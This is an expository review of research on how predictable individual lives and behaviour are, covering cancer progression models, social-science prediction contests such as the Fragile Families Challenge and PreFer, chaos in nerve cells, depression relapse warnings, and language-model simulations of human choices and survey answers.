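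The two findings are compatible, since cancers may follow only a few paths without researchers knowing which ones. *A picture guide to cancer progression and monotonic accumulation models* (Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston, 2024) explains that ordinary sequencing makes the paths harder to identify because it mixes DNA from many cells. If half the cells have mutation A and the other half have B, the sample can look as if A and B occurred together in the same cells. One of the TRACERx kidney tumours had five BAP1 mutations and three SETD2 mutations, but never both kinds in the same group of cells.

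Even a tumour's past can be uncertain. In *Learning mutational graphs of individual tumour evolution*, Ramazzotti, Graudenzi and colleagues (2017) ran an existing method on data from single cells of one breast cancer, and it returned 10,000 equally good family trees of mutations.

### Why cancer rates are regular

In 1954 the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll explained why death rates from many cancers rise steeply with age. They supposed that a cell must go through n rare changes in a fixed order before it becomes cancerous. If each change has a small, constant chance of happening per year, the chance that any one has happened by age t is roughly proportional to t, and the chance that all n have happened is proportional to tⁿ. The rate of new cases is the slope of this curve:

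rate = k × tⁿ⁻¹,

where k is a constant. Armitage and Doll found that death rates rose with roughly the sixth power of age, which would mean about seven changes. Doubling the age from 40 to 80 then multiplies the rate by 2⁶ = 64.

If the rate is 2 cases per 100,000 people a year at age 40, it is 128 per 100,000 at 80. In a million 80-year-olds, the model predicts 1,280 cases, and chance alone would usually change the total by only a few dozen. It also gives each person the same 0.13 percent risk, because age is its only input. Nor does the curve identify the changes that lead to cancer. *Computational Cancer Biology* notes that researchers once described bowel cancer as a simple sequence of mutations in three genes, but that this cannot explain the variety they now find in tumours.

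### How much of cancer is bad luck?

In 2015 the mathematician Cristian Tomasetti and the cancer geneticist Bert Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer. They found that cancer was more common in tissues whose stem cells, which replenish the tissue, divide more often over a lifetime. The correlation was 0.81, so differences in the number of divisions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in risk between tissues. Many newspapers reported that two-thirds of cancers were due to bad luck.

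The correlation that Tomasetti and Vogelstein found does not show what share of cancer cases comes from outside causes. If a pollutant made every type of cancer ten times as common, nine in ten cases would be due to the pollutant, but the correlation would be the same. This is because they compared the logarithms of the risks, and multiplying every risk by ten adds the same amount to each logarithm. In 2016 Song Wu and colleagues used other methods to estimate that unavoidable processes inside the body account for less than 10 to 30 percent of lifetime cancer risk.

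Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein replied in 2017 with a different measure, estimating that random copying errors cause about two-thirds of the mutations in cancers. They said this is consistent with many cancers being preventable. For example, a lung cancer might need three mutations, two from copying errors and one from smoking. The person would not have developed that cancer without smoking, even though copying errors caused two-thirds of its mutations. These figures don't measure how accurately anyone could predict who will get cancer, which also depends on what the forecaster knows about each person.

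### What AI adds

Delphi-2M, an AI model that Shmatko and colleagues described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), forecasts more than 1,000 diseases, including many cancers. It works much like a language model, but uses the order of a person's past diagnoses, along with their sex, weight, smoking and drinking, to predict which diagnoses will come next and when. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study, and tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it.

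A common score for such forecasts, the AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to someone who develops the disease than to someone who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people will develop a certain cancer, and a model with a score of 0.76 picks out the 1,000 with the highest estimated risk. If the risk scores follow bell curves, this group will include about 40 of the 100 future patients and 960 people who will not get that cancer. The ranking could still help a health service decide whom to screen.

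Other AI models try to predict what happens inside a cell when a researcher switches a gene on or off. If they worked well, they might help to explain which cells will resist a drug. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared seven such models with very simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. None of the AI models predicted the effect of changing two genes at once better than a method that just added the two separate effects. If one change raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and the other by 3, this method predicts a rise of 5.

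The result depends partly on how researchers score the predictions. Most genes hardly respond to a given change, so a method that predicts the same average response every time can have a small total error while revealing nothing about the particular gene. Miller and colleagues (2025) argued that AI models beat such methods when the score gives more weight to the genes that respond. But these tests cover only cells shortly after a change that a researcher chose. Forecasting a relapse would also require knowing which mutations the tumour's cells already have and which they will acquire next.

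## Contests to predict the lives of individual people

AI models can rank people by their risk of many diseases, but researchers have had less success forecasting which families will lose their homes or which teenagers will do well at school. The best evidence comes from contests in which many teams try to predict the same things about the same people. Even the winning entries have made large errors, and models with only a few variables have often done nearly as well. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know how much better such predictions could get.

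### The Fragile Families Challenge

In a prediction contest, the organisers give every team the same data. They reveal the outcomes for some people so that the teams can build models, and keep the rest secret for scoring. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, call this the common task method. They argue that it makes a low score informative, because nobody can blame the score on one researcher's choice of method. A high score is also hard to dismiss, because a model that has only memorised the known cases will do badly on the hidden ones.

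Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge in 2017. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. Competing teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

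The organisers reported the results as R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. Suppose two teenagers have grade averages of 2 and 4, and the average in the training data is 3. Guessing 3 for both is wrong by one point each time, so the squared errors add up to 2. If a model is wrong by 0.9 points each time, its squared errors add up to 1.62, and its R² is 1 − 1.62/2 = 0.19.

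The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winners were only slightly better than a model with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three of these described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

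The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They all predicted some children's grades well and others badly, and the badly predicted grades tended to be unusually high or low. Combining the entries hardly helped, because averaging only removes errors that differ between models.

### Almost 500 outcomes at age 15

Six outcomes cover only a small part of a person's life, and the organisers might have picked unusually difficult ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict…*, therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from the teenager's breakfast habits to the household's income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With so many models, some will score well by luck, so they chose the best model on one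 part of the data and scored it on another.

The median R² was 0.03, which corresponds to a typical error about 1.5 percent smaller than guessing the average would give. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the winning model was no better than that guess. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a model that used only one variable. The winner's median gain in R² was 0.01, and for some outcomes the simple model did better. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06.

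| Outcome at age 15 | R² of winning model | R² with one variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The winning model predicted height no better than a model with two variables. It scored 0.62, almost twice as high as the simple model, which makes height look like an exception, but the simple model used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, the two-variable model also scored 0.62.

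Outcomes that combined several survey questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random errors in single answers partly cancel out when the answers are combined. Outcomes about parents were also easier to predict than those about teenagers, possibly because adults' lives are more stable.

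These models were standard, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods. They also used only half of the families, keeping the other half for a later check. But on the five outcomes that were also in the Challenge, their scores were similar to those of the winning teams, so their automated procedure does not seem unusually weak. A few thousand families may still be too few to learn from.

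### Treating a life as a text

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger source of data, Danish government records from 2008 to 2015. These cover about six million people and give the day of each event. The paper's model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It treats a life as a text in which each event, such as a pay rise or a visit to hospital, is a sentence.

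The researchers used life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.41, 11 percent better than the methods they compared it with. They presented this as a contrast to the Fragile Families Challenge and wrote that accurate individual predictions "are indeed possible". That was too optimistic, because a score of 0.41 is far from perfect, and predicting deaths from medical and work records is a different task from predicting a child's grades six years ahead.

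### Who will have a child within three years?

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a later Dutch contest that was a fairer test of whether more data and newer methods improve predictions. Teams used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

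In the first part, 147 researchers worked with survey data on health, relationships, values and plans for children. The organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 of the people surveyed. In the second part, 12 teams worked with government registers covering almost six million people. The registers recorded people's incomes, education, homes, family ties, neighbours and colleagues, but not whether they wanted children.

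Only 15 percent of the people in the registers had a child in those three years. A model that predicted "no child" for everyone would therefore be right 85 percent of the time without identifying a single parent. To avoid rewarding this, the organisers used a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and recall is the share of actual parents whom the model found:

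F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best register model had a precision of 55 percent and a recall of 64 percent, so its F1 was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / 1.19 = 0.59. The best survey model had an F1 of 0.76. The table applies these results to 1,000 people.

| | Survey | Registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who had a child | 220 | 150 |
| Parents the best model found | 145 | 96 |
| Parents it missed | 75 | 54 |
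| People it wrongly expected to have a child | 15 | 79 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The two scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22 percent of the people in the survey had a child. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the survey score fell to 0.63. They also tested both winning models on the same people, and the register model had the larger squared error. The registers contained thousands of times as much data, but this did not make up for the information they lacked.

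People's intentions seem to be the most important missing information. A model that used only whether and when people in the survey planned to have a child scored 0.64, and most contest entries did no better. A model that used basic facts such as age, education, partnership and existing children scored only 0.25.

Both winning models used decision trees, which sort people with a series of yes-or-no questions. In the register contest, a transformer trained on life histories and a language model given them as ordinary text each scored 0.57, slightly below the trees' 0.59. Training on more people would probably not have helped much either, since the register model improved very little after the first 100,000.

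Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, had more success with a language model they trained on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. The model correctly predicted the type of the next event in a person's life 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for decision trees. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for the trees.

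This suggests that language models can be better at predicting when things happen. But the researchers chose and trained the competing models themselves, whereas in PreFer rival teams each tried to win. Some events in the German data are also easy to predict from the previous one, such as the end of military service after its start. Predicting what comes next in a record is often easier than predicting whether a particular event will happen within three years.

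### How much is chance in conception?

Even if a forecaster knew exactly who wanted a child, some predictions would be wrong. To have a baby within three years, a couple must conceive within about the first 27 months. If their chance is 5 percent a month, the probability that they will conceive in time is

1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75.

The best forecast is that they will, and it will be wrong for a quarter of such couples. Miscarriages would make it wrong more often.

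Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the highest score a model could reach given this kind of chance. They created artificial people with the ages, partnerships and intentions of real women in the survey. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child started trying immediately and never stopped. Chance then determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Some couples who were not trying also had a child by chance, through contraceptive failure.

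They then trained a simple model on some of the artificial people and tested it on others. They gave the model each person's age, partnership status and intentions, and only these and chance affected the births. The model's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's, and between 0.88 and 0.96 for one like the registers'. The lower figure in each range comes from assuming that contraceptive failure causes 17 percent of births, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, and the higher from assuming that it causes 1 percent.

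The best real models fell well short of these ceilings, so chance in conception and pregnancy does not explain all their errors. The simulated forecaster used to set the register model's ceiling also had information on everyone's intentions, which put the register model at a disadvantage.

The true ceiling could be higher or lower. Genetic or medical data might one day predict part of what the simulation treats as chance, which would raise the ceiling. But the simulation doesn't include couples separating, changing their minds or putting off trying for a child, all of which would make births harder to predict. Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the role of chance overall.

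### What the models missed

After the Fragile Families Challenge, co-organiser Sara McLanahan told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction.

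Prediction error has two parts. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with a given set of inputs, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Learning error is the extra error a model makes when it fails to match that predictor.

Suppose that half of the children with a certain set of survey answers end up with a grade average of 2 and the other half with 4. The best single prediction is 3, which is wrong by one point for every child, so the irreducible error, measured as the average squared error, is 1. If a model predicts 2.8 instead, it is wrong by 0.8 for half the children and 1.2 for the rest. Its average squared error is (0.64 + 1.44)/2 = 1.04, and the additional 0.04 is learning error.

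The interviews suggest several reasons why children with similar data had different grades. Some important events happened after the last survey that the teams could use. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died and she later dropped out of school. Charles took online classes, and for one term he did them in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for him, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother found out.

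In other cases, the survey had missed circumstances that already existed. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

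These explanations are plausible, but it is easier to explain a bad year afterwards than to predict it. Some children who fight with their parents still do well at school. Lundberg and colleagues reduced one source of bias by not telling the main interviewer in each case the child's actual or predicted grades. But we cannot tell from the interviews how much of the total error each cause produced.

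Records on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions could reduce irreducible error, but it would also increase the number of possible patterns to sort through. With 1,000 variables, a model with a term for each variable and every pair of variables has 500,500 numbers to estimate. The teams in the Challenge had grades for at most 2,121 families to learn from. Because all the teams had to learn from the same small group, their similar mistakes do not prove that the errors were irreducible.

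### Can anyone know the limit?

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling prediction error irreducible without specifying the data available for the prediction. An outcome that nobody can predict from today's surveys may be easy to predict with information not yet collected. They quote Laplace's passage about the intellect that knows everything, and their diagram of prediction error shows Laplace's demon making no error.

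Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be partly random, but argue that nobody can measure the random part, because a researcher can never be sure of having found every useful input, measured it perfectly and used the best model. They conclude that people should speak only tentatively about how predictable something is, and only with respect to current data and technology.

Lundberg and colleagues also say that irreducible error depends on the inputs and the outcome that someone chooses. Their disagreement with Yan and Rahal is more about how predictable lives will be. They think that low predictability will be normal when researchers use long-running surveys to forecast lives, except over very short periods or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future".

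PreFer partly supports both views. The question about intentions shows that one good input can be more useful than records on millions of people, so today's scores are a poor guide to the best possible ones. But the simulation shows that researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of chance from biology, without trying every possible input. Yan and Rahal, both co-authors of the PreFer study, are right that this does not establish a permanent limit. However, predicting the month of conception might require data on cells and individual menstrual cycles that nobody is likely to collect for a whole population.

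The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more pessimistic. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he argues that AI will fail at some prediction problems because the necessary data are missing, not because the outcomes are random. Too many factors matter, and people constantly influence one another. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he uses the Fragile Families Challenge to argue that much of any individual life is "functionally unpredictable". He concedes that an AI might succeed if it could "know everything about everything", which is close to what Laplace required of his demon.

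Sunstein agrees with Yan and Rahal that missing information is a large part of the problem, but he doubts that anyone could ever collect enough of it. For some outcomes, he is probably right. One of his examples, in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, is the singer Connie Converse, who disappeared in 1974 after a career that almost nobody noticed. Decades later, a student happened to hear one of her songs on the radio and tracked down her brother, which led to an album of her recordings and a cult following. Nobody could have predicted that from a realistic survey of her life in 1974. But his doubt goes too far if it extends to most of what matters in a life. Household income can be predicted moderately well six years ahead from a single variable, and people's stated intentions help predict who will have a child.

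### Low scores do not prove chaos

A low R² in these contests can have several causes, so the score alone doesn't show that human lives are chaotic, like the weather. The course notes *Limits to prediction* (Narayanan and Salganik, 2020) list sensitivity to small differences as one possible reason lives are hard to predict, along with accidents, unmeasured facts, too few people to learn from, badly chosen outcomes and patterns that change over time. The contests would also produce low scores if a coin toss decided every child's grades.

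Some of the stories resemble chaos. Narayanan and Salganik describe how an eviction can make someone lose a job, which can lead to further problems, so a small early difference between two people may grow. But the growth need not be exponential, and it may stop. Bella's case doesn't require such growth, because her father's death was a large shock that wasn't in the earlier data.

Researchers can test some laboratory systems for chaos by restarting them from nearly the same state, but they cannot restart a life. The contests compare different people, who were never in nearly the same state, and the Fragile Families data describe them only at intervals of one to six years.

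## Laboratory and diary studies of human thought and behaviour

Researchers can't restart a person's life, but they can give a nerve cell the same input many times, ask a patient about his mood ten times a day, or have a volunteer make hundreds of similar choices. Some nerve cells behave chaotically in experiments, but this doesn't show that people do. AI models predict people's next choices in repetitive tasks fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting people's answers to new questions.

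### Chaos in nerve cells

The squid giant axon is a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide, thick enough for experimenters to control the voltage across its membrane. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* explains that the fibre rests at some sodium concentrations, fires regularly at others, and fires in unpredictable bursts at concentrations in between. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of the evidence, notes that some of these experiments used conditions far from those in a living animal. But it also reports chaos in more natural conditions, including in a lobster nerve cell that can switch between regular and chaotic firing.

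Small circuits can be chaotic too. In one group of connected cells from a guinea pig's brain, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so they grew about 1,000-fold within a tenth of a second. The retina's response to a flashing light becomes chaotic in stages as the flashes speed up. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it is chaotic.

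None of this settles whether the whole brain is chaotic. According to AI Impacts, cells that are chaotic on their own sometimes fire regularly once connected to others. Conversely, *Philosophy of the Spike* explains that a network can be chaotic even if each cell in it responds reliably to its inputs. *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits* reports that moving a single electrical pulse, or spike, in the cortex changes the timing of later ones. Yet cortical cells respond quite consistently to the same sight or sound, and *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* argues that pure chaos would make this impossible.

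Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of millions of cells. Researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearer, and errors in them double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but seizures are a poor guide to ordinary thought. *Voluntary Generation of Hyperchaotic Visuo-Motor Patterns* also found signs of chaos in the movements of people who were deliberately being unpredictable, but this is weak evidence about how they move the rest of the time.

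Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask whether the brain is mostly chaotic, and whether chaos amplifies uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about behaviour. They call these questions "at least in part, currently unsolved", though they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second.

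That may be true of the exact timing of spikes, but behaviour need not depend on exact timing. A woman who is asked her name will give the same answer even if some of her neurons fire a millisecond late. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or because their long-run statistics are stable.

### Warning signs before a relapse

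Some psychologists think that depression can begin at a tipping point, like those in the climate. If so, a person's mood should recover more and more slowly from small upsets as a relapse approaches.

Suppose that a fraction a of any departure from someone's usual mood remains at the next rating, and that daily events add random changes with a variance of s². The variance of the person's mood is then

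s² / (1 − a²).

If a is 0.5, a drop of 4 points shrinks to 2 points by the next rating and 1 point by the one after. If a rises to 0.9, the drop is still 3.6 points at the next rating and 3.2 at the one after, and the variance is about four times as large. Researchers therefore look for a rise in the variance and in the autocorrelation, which measures how similar each rating is to the one before and equals a in this example.

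The first study of this kind in a single patient, by Wichers and colleagues in 2016, followed a man with a history of depression. According to *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series*, he rated his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days while coming off an antidepressant. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the dose went down. His symptoms suddenly got worse on day 127, after his mood had begun recovering more slowly.

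*Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with more severe symptoms generally had moods that varied more and took longer to settle. In some studies, such moods predicted worse mental health up to two and a half years later. But these studies compared different people, whereas a useful warning has to show when a particular person is about to change.

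Later studies followed individuals for months. The table gives results from the review by Helmich and colleagues for warnings based on autocorrelation. A hit is a change in symptoms that followed a warning, and a false alarm is a warning in someone whose symptoms did not change. The ranges come from different analyses of the same data.

| People studied | People or episodes with a change | Hits | False alarms |
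| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young adults at risk of mental illness | 26 | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 15 | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| Adults recovered from depression, five ratings a day | 19 | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| Adults recovered from depression, ten ratings a day on 24 days | 22 | 0% | 0% |
| Adults in treatment for depression | 9 | 44% | 27% |

Among the young adults, warnings were as common in people whose symptoms stayed the same as in those who got worse, so they did not predict who would get worse. Warnings were more informative for recovered patients with five ratings a day, but most relapses still came without one. The numbers are small, and the studies used different methods.

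Under the theory, a warning might not appear for several reasons. A bereavement can cause depression in someone whose mood was recovering normally, and a person may also get worse gradually without ever reaching a tipping point. Even if recovery slows down, a few ratings a day may be too few to detect it. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025) add in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* that the theory applies only to people who start from a stable mood, which rules out some patients with bipolar disorder. They think the results may be mixed because some studies did not meet the theory's assumptions.

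That is possible, but Helmich and colleagues point out that researchers could explain away any failure this way, which would make the theory almost impossible to refute. The explanation also doesn't help a doctor who cannot tell in advance which kind of change is coming.

A simpler method may work better. Researchers use several weeks of ratings from a healthy period to work out a person's normal range, and raise an alarm when a moving average of later ratings leaves that range. In one analysis, this caught 45 to 82 percent of relapses, with false alarms in 11 to 42 percent of people who stayed well. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* used only ratings of restlessness and reported a hit rate of 68 percent and a false-alarm rate of 26 percent. In about two-thirds of the people whose restlessness rose before a relapse, the alarm came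 more than a month before the main symptoms.

Suppose doctors monitored 1,000 people, of whom 100 would relapse. At these rates, 68 of the 100 would trigger an alarm, as would about 237 of the other 900, so only 22 percent of the alarms would be right. That might be good enough to justify a phone call, but not a change of medication.

### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

In many psychology experiments, people make similar choices again and again, for example between two slot machines with different chances of paying out. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 such experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama, a language model from Meta, further on this text to make a model called Centaur. They then tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of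 the training.

Each model's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64 percent. Models that psychologists designed for the specific experiments scored 0.56, or about 57 percent, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

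It also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one, people chose between magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the original version, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a psychological model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a formula that makes such scores easier to interpret. With k options, a model captures this share of the available information:

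(ln k − score) / ln k.

With two options, a score of 0.51 means that Centaur captured 26 percent of the information needed to predict every choice with certainty. The psychological model captured 12 percent.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well but doubt that it models the mind. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always choose the letter J. If Centaur had followed this order, it would have predicted people's choices very poorly. Its predictions did get worse, but they were still better than those of the psychological models. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies partly on statistical patterns in people's earlier choices.

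Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can predict choices well without behaving like a person. Suppose a woman chooses machine A 50 times, then notices that B has started paying better and chooses it 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be right on 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the model plays the game itself, it will never switch. When Namazova and colleagues made Centaur play a similar game, it switched less reliably than a simple learning model, and in some runs it did not switch at all.

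Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur make its own choices in a game that tests how people explore unfamiliar options. They found that it earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the same kind of game and found that its behaviour differed substantially from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports that other researchers object to Centaur's superhuman memory and reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think.

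Centaur may still be useful for developing theories. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories based on its simulated choices can generalise to people.

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built CORE, a model that predicts human choices, from a few well-known psychological principles. CORE compares each new event with a prediction based on its memory, stores the difference, and gradually loses what it has stored. They trained it on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. For people whose choices were not in the training data, its total error was about a third lower than Centaur's, although Centaur is roughly 100,000 times larger.

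When CORE generated its own choices, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original experiments found. It did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it has no information about the world outside the experiments. CORE was trained on data from other people doing the same experiments, an advantage Centaur may not have had in every case. Still, its success suggests that predicting choices in these tasks does not require a large language model.

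### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Market researchers and social scientists would like to replace some of their volunteers with language models, which are faster and cheaper. A model might predict a group's average response, or it might imitate one particular person, in which case researchers call it a digital twin.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested both uses in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a digital twin of each volunteer by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, opinions, abilities and background. The volunteers and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain news article.

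Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. If the answers follow bell curves, twins with this correlation would correctly predict which of two people gives the higher answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Twins given only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and political party, had a correlation of 0.15.

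Peng and colleagues also measured how close the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer one point off is wrong by a sixth of the range, so it scores 83 percent.

| What the model knew | Average closeness | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers) | 63% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73% | 0.08 |
| 14 basic facts | 75% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 75% | 0.20 |

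A closeness of 75 percent is only two points above the 73 percent scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers score 63 percent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models with a low average error often gave answers close to those they would give for people in general.

The twins did not predict group averages very well either. They missed the real average by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, about the error we would expect from asking only eight to ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

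When a language model simulates people whose responses vary too little, it exaggerates experimental effects measured in standard deviations. Suppose an advertisement raises people's rating of a product by half a point, and ratings normally have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The effect is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33 standard deviations. If the model also predicts a rise of half a point, but its simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the effect is 2 standard deviations, six times as large.

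Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tried to correct this with a model called Chiron. They trained it to match the averages and spread of people's answers in 63 published experiments, then tested it on 15 others. Chiron predicted the correct direction of the effect in 38 of 42 comparisons. Its estimates of effect size were wrong by 0.22 standard deviations on average, compared with between 1.25 and 3.9 for leading general-purpose models. This is a big improvement, but psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so an error of this size could hide a small effect completely. That average error was also calculated from only 25 effects.

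Chiron was less successful with individuals. When it estimated people's traits and feelings from what they had written, its estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with their own reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for other models. On multiple-choice questions, it chose a person's actual answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 42 percent for the other models. The number of options varied, so 50 percent is not the rate expected from chance.

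### How consistent are people with themselves?

Some prediction errors arise because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by asking the question again, perhaps two weeks later.

Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which digital twins scored 72 percent. This was 88 percent of the score people got when researchers compared their answers on two occasions, so people agreed with themselves about 82 percent of the time (0.72/0.88). The twins look nearly as good as possible partly because random answers also earn a large part of the score. If random answers would have scored 63 percent in that study too, the twins covered only 9 of the 19 points between guessing and people's own consistency.

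People's agreement with themselves is also not quite the highest score a model can reach. Suppose a man says yes to a question on 80 percent of days and no on the rest, independently each time. His answers on two days will agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If a man answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time. It predicts better than his own earlier answer does, because that answer was sometimes unusual for him. Without information about his state on the day, no model can do better than 80 percent, and the other 20 percent is irreducible error.

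A similar limit applies to correlations. If people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.64, and only random variation separates them, a model of their stable views can reach a correlation of at most √0.64 = 0.8. Inconsistency alone could explain the twins' correlation of 0.20 only if the correlation between people's answers and their own later answers were 0.04. That is very unlikely, since Peng and colleagues report that the volunteers' original answers were highly consistent. Most of the gap must come from information the model lacked or from its limited ability to infer answers.

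### Are averages and traits easier to predict than single acts?

Averaging removes much of the variation between people, so we would expect a group's average to be easier to predict than one person's answer. Stable traits should be easier too, because a trait is a kind of average over many acts. Suppose that any two of a person's acts, such as being on time for two different meetings, have a correlation of 0.2 across people. The correlation between the averages of two separate sets of 20 acts is then

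20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.83.

The contests to predict teenagers' lives fit this pattern, because scores that combined several answers were easier to predict than single answers.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Chiron is much better at predicting the direction of an average effect than at predicting a person's answer, but the two tests use different scores. General-purpose models also make large errors about averages. A person's next act can be easy to predict if it resembles the last one, as it often does in Centaur's experiments. A particular person's response to something new seems to be the hardest to predict.

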